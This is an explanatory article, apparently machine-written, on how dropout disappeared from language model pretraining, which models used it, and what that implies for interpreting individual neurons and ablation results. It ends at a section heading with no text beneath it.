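# Dropout's disappearance from language model pretraining and what it means for the study of individual neurons

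## What are dropout, neurons and a privileged basis?

Dropout is a method of training neural networks that sets a random selection of the network's internal values to zero at every training step. It guards against overfitting, where a network fits its training examples closely but does badly on new ones. Early transformer language models, the forerunners of today's chatbots, used dropout in training, but most later ones did not, including DeepMind's Chinchilla and EleutherAI's open Pythia models.

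Dropout's disappearance matters for interpretability, the study of what the parts of a trained network compute. Researchers in this field often examine one neuron at a time, or remove part of a network and measure how much worse it performs. Dropout gave them a reason to expect single neurons to be meaningful and networks to keep working when a part is removed. Those expectations need other support in models trained without dropout.

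### How dropout works

A layer of a network passes on a list of numbers, its activations, h = (h₁, …, hₙ). The dropout rate p is the probability that any one of them becomes zero at a given training step. For each number the software draws a random mask value mᵢ, which is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise, and it replaces hᵢ with

h′ᵢ = mᵢhᵢ / (1 − p)

The division scales up the remaining activations so that the average signal stays the same. With p = 0.25, they grow by a factor of 1/0.75, or 4/3. If the activations are (3, 6, 0.9, 1.5) and the mask removes the second, the next layer receives (4, 0, 1.2, 2). Over many steps, the second activation becomes 8 three-quarters of the time and 0 otherwise, which averages to the original 6.

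Dropout is normally turned off when people use the finished model. According to the documentation of PyTorch, a popular machine learning library, dropout then acts as an identity function, which returns its input unchanged. Two models of the same design, one trained with dropout and one without, therefore run the same calculation in use and can differ only in their weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

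Older papers use different conventions for scaling and for p. Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012), in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, dropped half the hidden units in training and then halved the outgoing weights at test time. In *Dropout*, Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) define p as the probability of keeping a unit, so their p = 0.8 is a dropout rate of 0.2 in the current convention. They note that scaling up the kept units during training has the same effect, given suitable learning rates and starting weights.

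Dropout was meant to prevent co-adaptation, in which a unit is useful only in combination with several specific other units. Co-adapted units can fit the training data very well but fail on new data. Hinton and colleagues reported that the best published result for an ordinary feedforward network without extra tricks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, was 160 test errors. Dropping half the hidden units and capping the size of each unit's incoming weights reduced this to about 130, and also dropping a fifth of the input pixels reduced it to about 110.

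### The parts of a transformer

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, at each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call these vectors the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each vector starts as an encoding of its token and is updated by a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP layer. Both layers read from the stream through a linear map (a matrix multiplication), then apply another linear map to their results and add the output to the stream.

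Attention layers move information between token positions. MLP layers work on each position separately, in three steps: a linear map, an activation function that acts on each resulting number by itself, and a linear map back to the stream. Leaving out constant offsets, and writing x for what the layer reads:

a = σ(W_in x), output = W_out a

The activation function σ may be ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero, or GELU, which is similar but smoother. A neuron is one coordinate of the vector a. In GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, the residual stream has 768 dimensions and each MLP layer has four times as many neurons, 3,072. Neuron i affects the rest of the model only by adding its own column of W_out, multiplied by its activation aᵢ, to the stream.

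### When is an axis special?

A vector's coordinates are its positions along a set of axes, called a basis. Rotating the axes changes the coordinates but not the vector. Studying a single coordinate therefore makes sense only if the network gives a reason to prefer one set of axes over another.

One test for a privileged basis is to rotate the activations and counter-rotate the weights that read them. If the network then behaves exactly as before, its design does not single out any axis. Rotating the residual stream this way leaves the network's behavior unchanged, at least approximately, because layers read and write through linear maps that can absorb the rotation. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tried this on a language model with 200 million parameters in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. They first replaced its normalization step, which rescales the stream before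 each layer, with a version that treats all directions alike, then applied a random rotation to every matrix touching the stream. The model's test loss, about 3.02 before the rotation, barely changed.

An elementwise function, which acts on each coordinate separately, breaks this symmetry. For example, rotating the vector (1, −1) by 45 degrees gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Applying ReLU first gives (1, 0), which the same rotation turns into (0.71, 0.71). The results differ because ReLU sets negative coordinates to zero, and the rotation here changes which coordinates are negative.

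A privileged basis is a set of axes that the architecture or the training treats differently from a rotated set. The mathematics of the architectural part is fairly complete. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) works out which invertible linear maps can pass through various activation functions. Without an activation function, any of them can. ReLU allows only permutations (reordering the neurons) combined with positive rescalings. *Relative Representations* (2024) gives a similar result for GELU, where each allowed map is a permutation combined with a rescaling. Neither function allows rotations that mix neurons.

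Godfrey and colleagues tested this difference on a small image classifier. They transformed the inputs to one of its ReLU layers, froze everything up to that point and retrained the later layers. The network recovered much better from a random reordering and rescaling than from a random rotation. *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies* (2026) develops activation functions that, unlike ReLU, commute with rotations, and a layer built on them has no individual neurons in the usual sense.

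So the neurons of an ordinary MLP layer form a privileged basis with or without dropout. In the residual stream, training can favour some axes even though the architecture does not. Elhage and colleagues found a few stream coordinates with extreme values, which should not happen if the axes were arbitrary. They suspected Adam, the usual training algorithm, which scales its updates separately for each weight. *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* supports this suspicion with small language models that did not show the effect when trained with plain gradient descent instead of Adam.

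### What a privileged basis does not guarantee

Three claims are easy to confuse: that these axes are special, that each neuron stands for something, and that a person can name what it stands for. Evidence for one may not support the next.

A basis is privileged when something distinguishes its axes. This does not guarantee that features, the properties of the input that a network represents (such as "this token is a verb"), align with those axes. On a common view, each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, and a feature is axis-aligned when its direction runs along a single coordinate. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats a privileged basis as a precondition for asking about alignment, and warns that features often fail to align with it. A privileged basis could even push features away from the axes.

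Interpretability is a third, separate question. A neuron could line up perfectly with a feature and still be hard to interpret, because no human has a concept for that feature. An observer could also learn more from a neuron that responds to a mixture of things than from a randomly chosen direction.

The best evidence that the three can occur together comes from image models. Godfrey and colleagues counted how many units in a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, matched human visual concepts, then repeated the count on rotated axes. Rotation reduced the number of interpretable units where a ReLU acted on the layer, but not in two networks with no activation function at the corresponding point. This suggests that the activation function causes the difference, though matching a list of visual concepts is a fairly narrow test of whether a unit can be understood.

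In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) separate two further questions about language models: whether the same axes recur in independently trained models, and whether those axes match interpretable features. They studied the residual stream, not MLP neurons, in 12 models. To test recurrence, they paired each coordinate in one model with its most correlated coordinate in another and checked the pairing on new sentences. The average correlation was 0.27 on the models' own axes and 0.25 after a random rotation, a small gap that appeared in every pair of models. Linguistic features also matched the original axes better than rotated ones on average. But a rotation chosen to maximize the match fit the features far better than the original axes did, so most of the structure they looked for does not lie along single coordinates.

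### Superposition and polysemantic neurons

One explanation for poor alignment is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. Features with overlapping directions interfere with one another. In a toy model, Elhage and colleagues found five features spread evenly around a plane, 72 degrees apart, so a strength of 1 on one feature reads as 0.31 on each of its neighbours. When features are rare, two seldom occur together, and an activation function can filter out much of the small false signal, so the benefit of representing more features may outweigh the interference.

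A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features. Superposition makes such neurons unavoidable in an MLP layer because the layer represents more features than it has neurons. Either can occur without the other, though. Superposition can occur in a space without special axes, where nobody would speak of neurons. And a layer with exactly as many features as neurons could still have polysemantic neurons if the feature directions weren't aligned with the axes.

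### Ablation

Researchers use ablation to test whether a model relies on a neuron, which they can't tell from what the neuron responds to. They replace the neuron's activation with another value and measure how the model's output changes. They can do the same with an attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention layer) or a whole layer.

The measured effect of an ablation depends on what replaces the original activation. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. Mean ablation uses the component's average over many inputs, and resample ablation uses its value on a different input. Suppose a neuron's activation is usually near 5 and is 6 on a particular sentence. Zero ablation removes all 6 units, most of which are present on other sentences too, while mean ablation removes only the 1 unit specific to this sentence. Zero may also be a value that later layers never received during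 training, in which case part of the damage comes from the unfamiliar input rather than the lost information.

A small effect is also hard to interpret. The component may have contributed little, or later components may have changed their output in a way that compensated for its loss, which is known as self-repair.

### Two claims about dropout

Dropout's mask, like ReLU, acts on one coordinate at a time, so dropping coordinates and then rotating is not the same as rotating and then dropping. The first claim, that dropout makes axes special, is based on this. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda listed whether dropout creates a privileged basis as an open question in *200 COP in MI: Exploring Polysemanticity and Superposition*, where "COP" stands for "concrete open problems".

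The original evidence comes from Srivastava and colleagues, who trained two networks to reconstruct handwritten digits, one with dropout and one without. Each had one hidden layer of 256 ReLU units, and both did about equally well. Without dropout, single units did not seem to detect anything meaningful, while with half the units dropped they detected edges, strokes and spots. This is suggestive, but it doesn't show whether dropout can create a privileged basis, because ReLU had already given both networks one. If dropout made the difference, it changed how well features lined up with axes that were already privileged. The judgement also rests on looking at pictures of the features.

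The other claim is that dropout makes networks redundant, so that other parts can cover for a missing one. Dropout in effect applies random zero ablation at every training step, and the network has to keep making good predictions regardless. Hinton and colleagues compared this to sexual reproduction, which on one theory favours achieving a function in several alternative ways, each using only a few genes, over relying on one large set of genes that must all be present.

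Srivastava and colleagues expected the units in a layer to keep learning different things under dropout. They considered duplicate units a poor defence against dropout, for the same reason that repeating a message is an inefficient way to get it through a noisy channel. On their account, the backup for a missing neuron would come from units that also do other work, and researchers running an ablation experiment would have to look for it across many components at once.

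## Which language models were pretrained with dropout, and how do we know?

Both claims about dropout apply only to models trained with it, and developers often leave the dropout rate out of their papers. The relevant rate is the one used in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text from a large collection. Fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on a narrower task, often follows, and some developers used dropout only then.

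Developers commonly used a dropout rate of 0.1 in the first few years of language model pretraining, and zero from about 2022. However, Meta still used dropout for OPT in 2022, and Microsoft used it for Phi-1 in 2023. The developers' papers on GPT-2, GPT-3 and Llama don't give a dropout rate.

| Model | Year | Dropout rate in pretraining | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original transformer, base | 2017 | 0.1 | Paper |
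| Original transformer, big | 2017 | 0.3 (English to German), 0.1 (English to French) | Paper |
| GPT-1 | 2018 | 0.1 | Paper |
| BERT | 2018 | 0.1 | Paper |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | Probably 0.1 | Inference from GPT-1; no mention in the paper |
| T5 | 2019 | 0.1 | Paper |
| T5 1.1 | 2020 | 0 | Developers' release notes |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | Unknown | No mention in the paper |
| Stanford's GPT-2 replicas | 2021 | 0.1 | List of settings in a later neuron study |
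| OPT | 2022 | 0.1, but 0 on embeddings | Paper |
| PaLM | 2022 | 0 | Paper |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 0 | Later statement by DeepMind researchers about a 7-billion-parameter version |
| Pythia | 2023 | 0 | Released training configuration |
| Llama | 2023 | Probably 0 | No mention in the paper |
| Phi-1 | 2023 | 0.1 | Paper |
| Phi-2 | 2023 | Unclear | Model configuration with 0.1 for residual dropout |
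| Qwen3 and gpt-oss | 2025 | Probably 0 | Model configurations with 0 for attention dropout |
| Research models with 323 million parameters | 2025 | 0.1 | Paper |
| GPT-2-style hobby models | 2026 | 0.1 and 0 | Developer's blog |

### The original transformer and its successors

Later papers give the 2017 transformer's dropout rate as either 0.1 or 0.3, and each figure is right for some of the models. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, trained translation models in two sizes, base and big. The base model used a rate of 0.1. The big model used 0.3 for English to German, which had about 4.5 million sentence pairs of training data, and 0.1 for English to French, which had 36 million.

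"Attention Is All You Need" also reports results for other dropout rates on the English-to-German base model. On BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches human ones, the model scored 24.6 without dropout, 25.8 at a rate of 0.1, and 25.5 at 0.2. Dropout helped at this scale, but the best rate depended on the model and the data.

It is less clear whether these models had attention dropout, which acts on the weights that control how much each token position draws on the others. Vaswani and colleagues describe residual dropout, which acts on each layer's output just before it joins the residual stream, and dropout on the embeddings, the vectors that encode the input tokens and their positions. Later, when discussing sentence parsing, they mention choosing "the dropout, both attention and residual", but the section they refer to describes no dropout on the attention weights.

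Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues report in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* that they trained OpenAI's first GPT model with residual, embedding and attention dropout, all at a rate of 0.1. They trained it for 100 epochs, or passes through the data, on over 7,000 unpublished books.

Google pretrained BERT, a 2018 model that fills in missing words, and T5, a 2019 model that turns one text into another, with a dropout rate of 0.1. For an improved T5, version 1.1, Google turned dropout off in pretraining. It explained in the release notes that this improved quality, and that users should turn dropout back on for fine-tuning. Google also pretrained PaLM, a 2022 language model, without dropout, and usually fine-tuned it with a rate of 0.1. Meta released OPT, its open counterpart to GPT-3, within weeks of PaLM, but used a rate of 0.1 everywhere except on the embeddings.

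### What was GPT-2's rate?

Interpretability researchers use GPT-2 a great deal, so the gap in its documentation matters more than most. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, do not mention dropout. The usual figure of 0.1 is an inference from their remark that the model "largely follows the details of the OpenAI GPT model", with a few modifications. The changes they list are:

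- normalization steps in different places, and one extra step at the end
- different starting weights
- a larger vocabulary
- a longer context (the amount of text the model can read at once)
- larger batches of training examples.

Removing dropout is not on the list, so GPT-2 presumably kept GPT-1's rate.

This inference is reasonable but not strong, since the list may be incomplete. The paper's results also hint that OpenAI had little need for dropout. All four sizes of GPT-2 still underfit the training data, meaning that more training would have improved them, and they did about equally well on training text and unseen text, so there was little overfitting for dropout to prevent. But a model trained with dropout might also show little overfitting because the dropout was working.

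OpenAI's published code for GPT-2 contains no dropout, but that does not settle the question either, because OpenAI released only the code for running the model, not the code for training it. Hugging Face's popular software library has its own version of GPT-2, with a default dropout rate of 0.1. That default may reflect what its programmers believed about GPT-2, or what they thought suitable for fine-tuning, but it is not a record of OpenAI's training run.

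The same figure appears in textbooks and blogs. *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32c* (Thomas, 2026) quotes the textbook author Sebastian Raschka, who assumes that GPT-2 inherited dropout from the original transformer. This adds no new evidence, because Raschka is inferring too.

In a later post, Thomas describes finding that dropout was turned off in the configuration Thomas had used to fine-tune OpenAI's GPT-2 models. Thomas calls this an error, and because the configuration was Thomas's own, it is not evidence of whether OpenAI used dropout when training the models in 2019.

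Thomas then tried fine-tuning with dropout. The OpenAI models did worse, but so did most of the other models in the test, even ones that Thomas had pretrained with dropout. The result therefore doesn't show that the OpenAI models were pretrained without it.

A dropout rate of 0.1 is still the best guess for GPT-2, but the case for that rate is weaker for GPT-3. OpenAI's researchers wrote in 2020 that GPT-3 used the same architecture as GPT-2, with some changes, and again gave no dropout rate. Assigning GPT-3 a rate of 0.1 therefore requires two inferences, from GPT-1 to GPT-2 and from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

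### The Stanford replicas

Researchers who want a GPT-2 with a known dropout rate can instead use the replicas of GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium that a Stanford University team released in 2021. The team released five versions of each, trained from different random starting weights. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024), which used the replicas to look for neurons that respond to the same inputs in all five versions, lists a dropout rate of 0.1 for both sizes.

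That list is second-hand and doesn't show where in the network dropout was applied, but it is better evidence than anyone has about dropout in OpenAI's own GPT-2.

In a neuron study, "GPT-2" can refer to OpenAI's original weights or to the replicas, which were trained separately. Gurnee and colleagues used the replicas. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write explanations of neurons in the company's own GPT-2 XL, so the uncertainty about the original model's dropout rate applies to their results.

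Other neuron studies did not use GPT-2. Voita and colleagues (2023) studied the neurons of OPT, whose developers documented a dropout rate of 0.1. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), an earlier study by Gurnee and colleagues, used Pythia, which was trained without dropout.

Comparing the Stanford replicas with Pythia doesn't isolate the effect of dropout. Pythia-160M, which Gurnee and colleagues studied alongside the replicas, has the same number of layers and neurons as the small replicas. But the models also differ in training data, position encoding, context length and numerical precision, and any of these could explain a difference between their neurons.

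### Chinchilla, Pythia and Llama

The evidence for Chinchilla comes from *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind interpretability paper that studies a model with about 7 billion parameters from the Chinchilla family. The paper states that the model was trained without dropout, stochastic depth or layer dropout. The last two methods skip whole layers at random during training.

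They had good reason to mention all three methods, since any of them might have explained the self-repair they observed after ablating attention layers. Their statement covers only the smaller model. However, they describe its architecture and training setup as identical to those of the original Chinchilla, apart from the number of parameters and the amount of data, so the original very likely had no dropout either.

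The evidence for Pythia is more direct because EleutherAI published its training settings. According to the blog post *Why dropout disappeared from modern LLMs*, the released configuration sets both attention dropout and "hidden dropout" to zero. Gurnee and colleagues also list a dropout rate of 0 for Pythia-160M. In EleutherAI's training software, "hidden dropout" means dropout on the output of a layer (residual dropout), not on the hidden neurons inside an MLP layer.

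Meta's 2023 Llama paper does not report using dropout, and people usually take this to mean that the model was trained without it. That is probably right, given that PaLM, Chinchilla and Pythia were all trained without it. But this inference is hard to reconcile with the usual argument about GPT-2, which assumes that a model kept its predecessor's settings unless its paper says otherwise. By that reasoning, Llama would have had dropout too, because its paper lists the main differences from the 2017 transformer and removing dropout is not among them.

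When a dropout rate isn't reported, people in practice assume whatever was common at the time, 0.1 in 2019 and zero in 2023. This is sensible, but it means that GPT-2 and Llama aren't independent evidence of when the practice changed.

### Why code and configuration files can mislead

Transformer code often includes dropout modules, which show where dropout would act but not whether it was used in training. A dropout module with a rate of zero passes its input on unchanged, so programmers can leave it in place and turn it on or off through a setting. Thomas's code works this way, and Thomas trained a model without dropout by changing one number in a settings file, without changing the program.

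The dropout rate in a released model's configuration file may not be the one used in pretraining. The file is meant for running or fine-tuning the model. Dropout is off when a model runs, so a wrong rate doesn't affect its output and can easily go unnoticed. Software libraries also fill in a default when the file gives no rate. Someone who loads OpenAI's GPT-2 through the Hugging Face library will see a rate of 0.1 regardless of what OpenAI used.

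T5 1.1 was pretrained without dropout, according to Google's notes, but its configuration on Hugging Face has a dropout rate of 0.1. That value makes sense for fine-tuning, since Google advised using dropout for that.

Microsoft's Phi models are a series of small models trained largely on textbook-like material. The Phi-1 paper reports attention and residual dropout of 0.1, but the configuration file released with the model sets every kind of dropout to zero. The file for Phi-1.5 also has zeros throughout, while the one for Phi-2 sets residual dropout to 0.1 and the rest to zero.

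The paper shows that Microsoft trained Phi-1 with dropout, although these files suggest that the first two Phi models were trained without it and that it was introduced for Phi-2. The Phi-2 file is therefore weak evidence too. Its value of 0.1 differs from the library's default of zero for Phi models, so somebody probably set it on purpose or carried it over from the training code. Confirming that Phi-2 was trained with dropout would require a statement from the developers or the training configuration itself.

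Pythia's configuration is more reliable because it comes from the training run, and it includes other settings that matter only in training, such as the learning rate. It is worth checking any configuration file for such settings before relying on it.

### Recent models

For most current models, the available evidence is the weaker kind. The configuration files for Alibaba's Qwen3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, both released in 2025, set attention dropout to zero and have no entry for residual dropout. As with Phi-1, this does not prove that the developers trained without dropout, but zero is still the most likely rate because it fits what other developers of large models have reported since 2022. Less is known about closed models. *Why dropout disappeared from modern LLMs* points out that the exact configurations of GPT-4, Claude and Gemini are not public.

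Some small research models still use dropout. *Attention Is Not All You Need* (2025), a study of what MLP layers contribute to a transformer, used a rate of 0.1 in models whose base version has 323 million parameters. It copied the size and shape of a small GPT-3 and trained each model for a single epoch, or one pass through the data. So a model may have been trained with dropout even if it is recent and was trained for only one epoch.

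Thomas's two GPT-2-style models are useful because they are a matched pair, with the same architecture, data and training apart from dropout. The baseline has 163 million parameters and a dropout rate of 0.1. Thomas then trained the second model on about 3.3 billion tokens with dropout set to zero. None of the well-known models in the table has a published counterpart that differs only in dropout.

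## Why did developers stop using dropout, and could it return?

Developers probably stopped using dropout in pretraining because they had begun training models on so much text that they used most of it only once. A model has little chance to overfit text that isn't repeated, so dropout adds noise without much benefit. Dropout helps again when developers run short of text and have to repeat it, so it could return in those cases. But developers could use other methods instead, and the main ones don't act on individual neurons.

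### The single-epoch argument

Komatsuzaki (2019) made an early version of the argument in *One Epoch Is All You Need*. At the time, developers usually repeated their data many times. Komatsuzaki listed 40 epochs for BERT and estimated either 20 or 100 for GPT-2, whose developers hadn't given a number. Komatsuzaki proposed collecting enough text that the model never sees the same passage twice, then removing dropout and every other guard against overfitting.

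If a model sees each passage only once, every batch of training text is as new to it as test text, so whatever lowers its loss (the error in its predictions) in training should also lower it on other text. Dropout then has no gap between training and test loss to close, but it still disrupts training. At a rate of 0.1 on the neurons of GPT-2 Small, it sets about 307 of the 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer to zero at every token position, and the model has to learn from predictions made without them.

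Komatsuzaki tested this by training a model with 45 million parameters for 65,000 steps, either on 450 million tokens seen once or on 45 million tokens seen ten times. Without dropout, the model trained on fresh text needed only 20,000 steps to match the best loss reached on repeated text. Dropout at a rate of 0.1 raised the loss and removed most of the difference between fresh and repeated text, so the extra data was largely wasted. The exception was a larger model with 128 million parameters, which did best on repeated text with a dropout rate of 0.1. This fits the argument, since a larger model can memorize more.

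Google turned dropout off for pretraining T5 1.1 but kept it for fine-tuning, where datasets are smaller and models usually train on them several times. This fits the argument that single-epoch pretraining doesn't need dropout. But developers rarely explained the change, so that argument is a likely reason for it rather than a documented one.

The argument also assumes that preventing overfitting is all dropout can do. Elhoushi, Pretko and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Drop Dropout*, question this by pointing to weight decay, which shrinks a network's weights slightly at every step. Developers first used weight decay to prevent overfitting too, but they still use it in single-epoch training, where it seems to help mainly by changing how training proceeds. Dropout might also have a second use, so the argument needed testing.

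### What happened when researchers tested it

In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) trained BERT and two sizes of Pythia (160 million and 1.4 billion parameters) at dropout rates of 0, 0.1 and 0.3. The models trained without dropout predicted text better. They also more often preferred a grammatical sentence to a slightly altered ungrammatical one (BLiMP), and they were better at answering questions about a passage (SQuAD) and judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI). One method of editing what a model has learned also worked better on them.

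This is good evidence that dropout hurts in single-epoch training at these sizes. But the largest model had only 1.4 billion parameters, so the result provides little direct evidence about models hundreds of times larger. The size of the BERT model is also unclear, because the main text describes BERT-base and an appendix describes BERT-Large, which is about three times as big.

The paper's text gives the direction of these differences but not their size. Smaller tests suggest they are modest. In the matched pair of models Thomas trained, removing dropout lowered the test loss from 3.692 to 3.641. That was more than three times the gain Thomas got from clipping large gradients, although the dropout comparison used only two training runs.

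*STLM Engineering Report* (Hillier, Guertler and colleagues, 2024) covers models with fewer than 100 million parameters. On a large collection of web text, a constant dropout rate of 0.1 raised prediction error from 2.29 to 2.34. But the model with dropout matched the one without it on two of five benchmarks and scored one percentage point higher on the other three. Most scores were close to guessing, so they couldn't have revealed a small loss of ability.

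### Does dropout help early in training?

"Dropout Reduces Underfitting", a 2023 paper by Zhuang Liu and colleagues, suggested from work on image classifiers that dropout might help even a model that isn't overfitting, provided that developers turn it off early. As Hillier and colleagues summarize it, different batches of data push a network in quite different directions early in training. Dropout was supposed to make these pushes more consistent, so that the network did not adapt too closely to a few unusual batches.

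Liu, Bauer and Manning found no such benefit in language models. They used dropout for about the first 35% of training and then turned it off, and these models did worse than models trained without dropout.

Hillier and colleagues had a more mixed result. Stopping dropout abruptly after 5,000 steps also made their model worse, with an error of 2.33 versus 2.29 without dropout. But lowering the rate gradually over those 5,000 steps reduced the error to 2.26. Perhaps the sudden change harmed the model. But an improvement of 0.03 in a very small model is weak evidence, and the researchers call the effect relatively weak.

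They also tested the proposed explanation by comparing the directions in which different batches pushed the weights. Dropout made these directions less consistent throughout training, especially early on, which is the opposite of what the explanation predicts. If early dropout does help language models, it probably helps for some other reason.

### What happens when data is repeated?

The single-epoch argument depends on a steady supply of new text, which may not last. *Pre-training Under Infinite Compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues) cites estimates that each year web text grows by about 3% while the compute spent on pretraining grows fourfold. Developers could then have enough compute to train for much longer than a single pass over their data.

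A little repetition does not create much need for dropout. Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that repeating data for up to about four epochs was nearly as good as using new text. Many more repetitions make the model worse. In *To Repeat or Not To Repeat*, Xue, Fu and colleagues (2023) trained one T5 model on about 34 billion tokens once, and another on about 134 million tokens 256 times. The first filled in missing text with 64.6% accuracy, and the second with 61.7%. Repetition hurt larger models more, and using higher-quality text from Wikipedia did not prevent the damage.

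Of the common remedies that Xue and colleagues tried, only dropout clearly helped. They could turn it on after a few epochs to keep early training fast, but they had to retune the dropout rate for very large models. Hillier and colleagues also found that dropout helped on a small dataset. A constant rate of 0.1 reduced prediction error on Simple English Wikipedia from 2.26 to 1.88, a far bigger effect than the slight harm it did on plentiful text.

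*What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (Gao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports the most useful recent test because it covers dropout in different parts of the network. The models had 0.6 billion parameters and were trained on 3 billion tokens for 120 epochs. Without dropout, the loss on unseen text began to rise after about 28 epochs, a sign of overfitting. The model without dropout averaged 46.8% on six benchmarks, while one with a dropout rate of 0.1 in its MLP layers averaged 51.3%. A rate of 0.3 also worked well, but 0.5 was too high. Attention dropout at 0.1 stopped the loss from rising but did little to improve the benchmark scores.

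The successful version was hidden-activation dropout, which in the paper's formula acts on the neurons, between the activation function and the second linear map. If developers adopted it for repeated data, they would again train models in which each neuron is dropped at random, which is the premise of the claim about axes.

Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, also found that dropout helped, in models with 1 billion parameters that saw 1 billion tokens 96 times. Both studies compared ordinary language models with diffusion language models, which learn to restore randomly removed tokens. In Ni and colleagues' study, dropout narrowed the diffusion model's lead but did not eliminate it. In Gao and colleagues' study, the ordinary model with MLP dropout beat the diffusion model, which averaged 48.1%. The groups used different data and model sizes,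 which may explain why their results differ, but both found that some dropout is better than none with this much repetition.

### Weight decay and masked text

Stronger weight decay is an alternative to dropout for training on repeated data. Kim and colleagues trained models on 200 million tokens and found that the usual weight decay of 0.1 was far too small to prevent overfitting. At that setting, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The best setting for both was 3.2, about 30 times the usual value, and with weight decay tuned this way, performance kept improving as models got larger. They estimated that an extremely large model trained this way would need less than half as much data to match the standard method's best result.

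Gao and colleagues found that MLP dropout beat stronger weight decay, 51.3% to 50.0%. But the strongest weight decay they tried was 0.5, and their results were still improving at that point, so the comparison doesn't show that dropout would beat the best weight decay setting.

Developers could also combine dropout with weight decay. Q Labs (2026) did so in the baseline for Slowrun, its public contest in training language models on limited data. The baseline model has 2.7 billion parameters and uses a dropout rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 1.6. Some people therefore already use dropout when data is scarce, but this example doesn't show how much of the model's performance comes from dropout.

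There is better evidence for combining weight decay with a different kind of noise. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, tested masked-input regularization, which hides random tokens from the model during training. For each passage x they made a copy x̃, in which a special mask token replaced some of the originals, and trained the model to predict the next token in both:

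L = L_next(x) + λ L_next(x̃)

Here L_next is the usual prediction loss, and λ sets how much the masked copy counts. The method doesn't change how people use the finished model, but training takes more computation because the model has to process each passage twice.

With 100 million tokens of repeated text and strong weight decay, masking reduced the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model from 3.347 to 3.317. The improvement was smaller in smaller models, but it appeared at all five sizes and in all five repetitions with different random seeds. Xu and colleagues estimated that masking helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique data. Weight decay mattered much more. Tuning it along with the other training settings cut the loss of a 257-million-parameter model from 3.88 to 3.42.

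Neither method gives a reason to study single coordinates. Weight decay shrinks all the weights in a matrix by the same fraction, so shrinking the matrix before or after rotating it gives the same result. Masked-input regularization replaces all of a token's coordinates at once. If developers settle on these methods, they could train on heavily repeated data without applying dropout to neurons again.

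### Dropping whole layers

Elhoushi and colleagues argue for bringing back dropout in another form, for single-epoch training as well. Layer dropout, also called stochastic depth, skips an entire transformer block at random during training. If x is the residual stream entering a block and f(x) is what the block would add to it, the result in training is

x′ = x + m f(x) / (1 − p)

The mask m works as in ordinary dropout, except that one number applies to the whole block and the whole passage, rather than a separate number to each coordinate at each token position.

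The main attraction of dropping whole blocks is speed. Computers can save time by skipping a whole block, but usually not by skipping the scattered activations that ordinary dropout sets to zero. The choice of drop rates affects the loss, though. In a model with 906 million parameters, using a constant drop rate of 0.1 for every block saved 10% of the training computation but raised the loss from 1.953 to 1.977. Dropping later blocks more often than earlier ones, and lowering all the rates to zero over the course of training, gave the same saving with a loss of 1.955.

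They used this schedule for their largest models, with these results:

| Parameters | Highest layer dropout rate | Training computation saved | Loss with all layers | Loss with every other layer skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion | 0 | 0% | 1.849 | 4.260 |
| 1.8 billion | 0.6 | 15% | 1.836 | 2.282 |
| 3.9 billion | 0 | 0% | 1.732 | 6.446 |
| 3.9 billion | 0.8 | 20% | 1.745 | 2.129 |
| 8.2 billion | 0.99 | 25% | 1.663 | 1.991 |

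Layer dropout slightly improved the loss at 1.8 billion parameters and slightly worsened it at 3.9 billion. *Don't Drop Dropout* reported a lower loss for the 3.9-billion-parameter model in its ICML 2026 conference abstract, but the later version of the paper has the figures shown here. These results include no 8.2-billion-parameter model trained without layer dropout for comparison. The case for the method is therefore that it makes training cheaper with little or no drop in accuracy, rather than that it reliably improves the model. That could still be enough for developers to adopt it, since pretraining is so expensive.

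The return of layer dropout would not revive the argument that dropout pushes features to align with the coordinate axes. Suppose a block's output is the vector (3, 1) and the dropout rate is 0.5, so that the values dropout keeps are doubled. Ordinary dropout can produce (0, 0), (6, 0), (0, 2) or (6, 2). Of these, (6, 0) and (0, 2) lie along the coordinate axes, and dropping coordinates along a rotated set of axes would produce different vectors. Layer dropout can produce only (0, 0) or (6, 2), whichever axes are used. It multiplies the whole vector by a single number, which scales every direction equally, so it does not push a network to align its features with particular coordinates.

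Layer dropout is relevant to the claim about redundancy, but for whole layers instead of neurons. The last column of the table shows that models trained with it performed much better when the researchers skipped every other layer, even though the dropout rate had fallen to zero by the end of training. A model can therefore keep the effects of dropout after its developers turn it off, so checking whether a model had dropout requires the rate for the whole training run, not just its final value.

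## Can dropout by itself make coordinate axes special?

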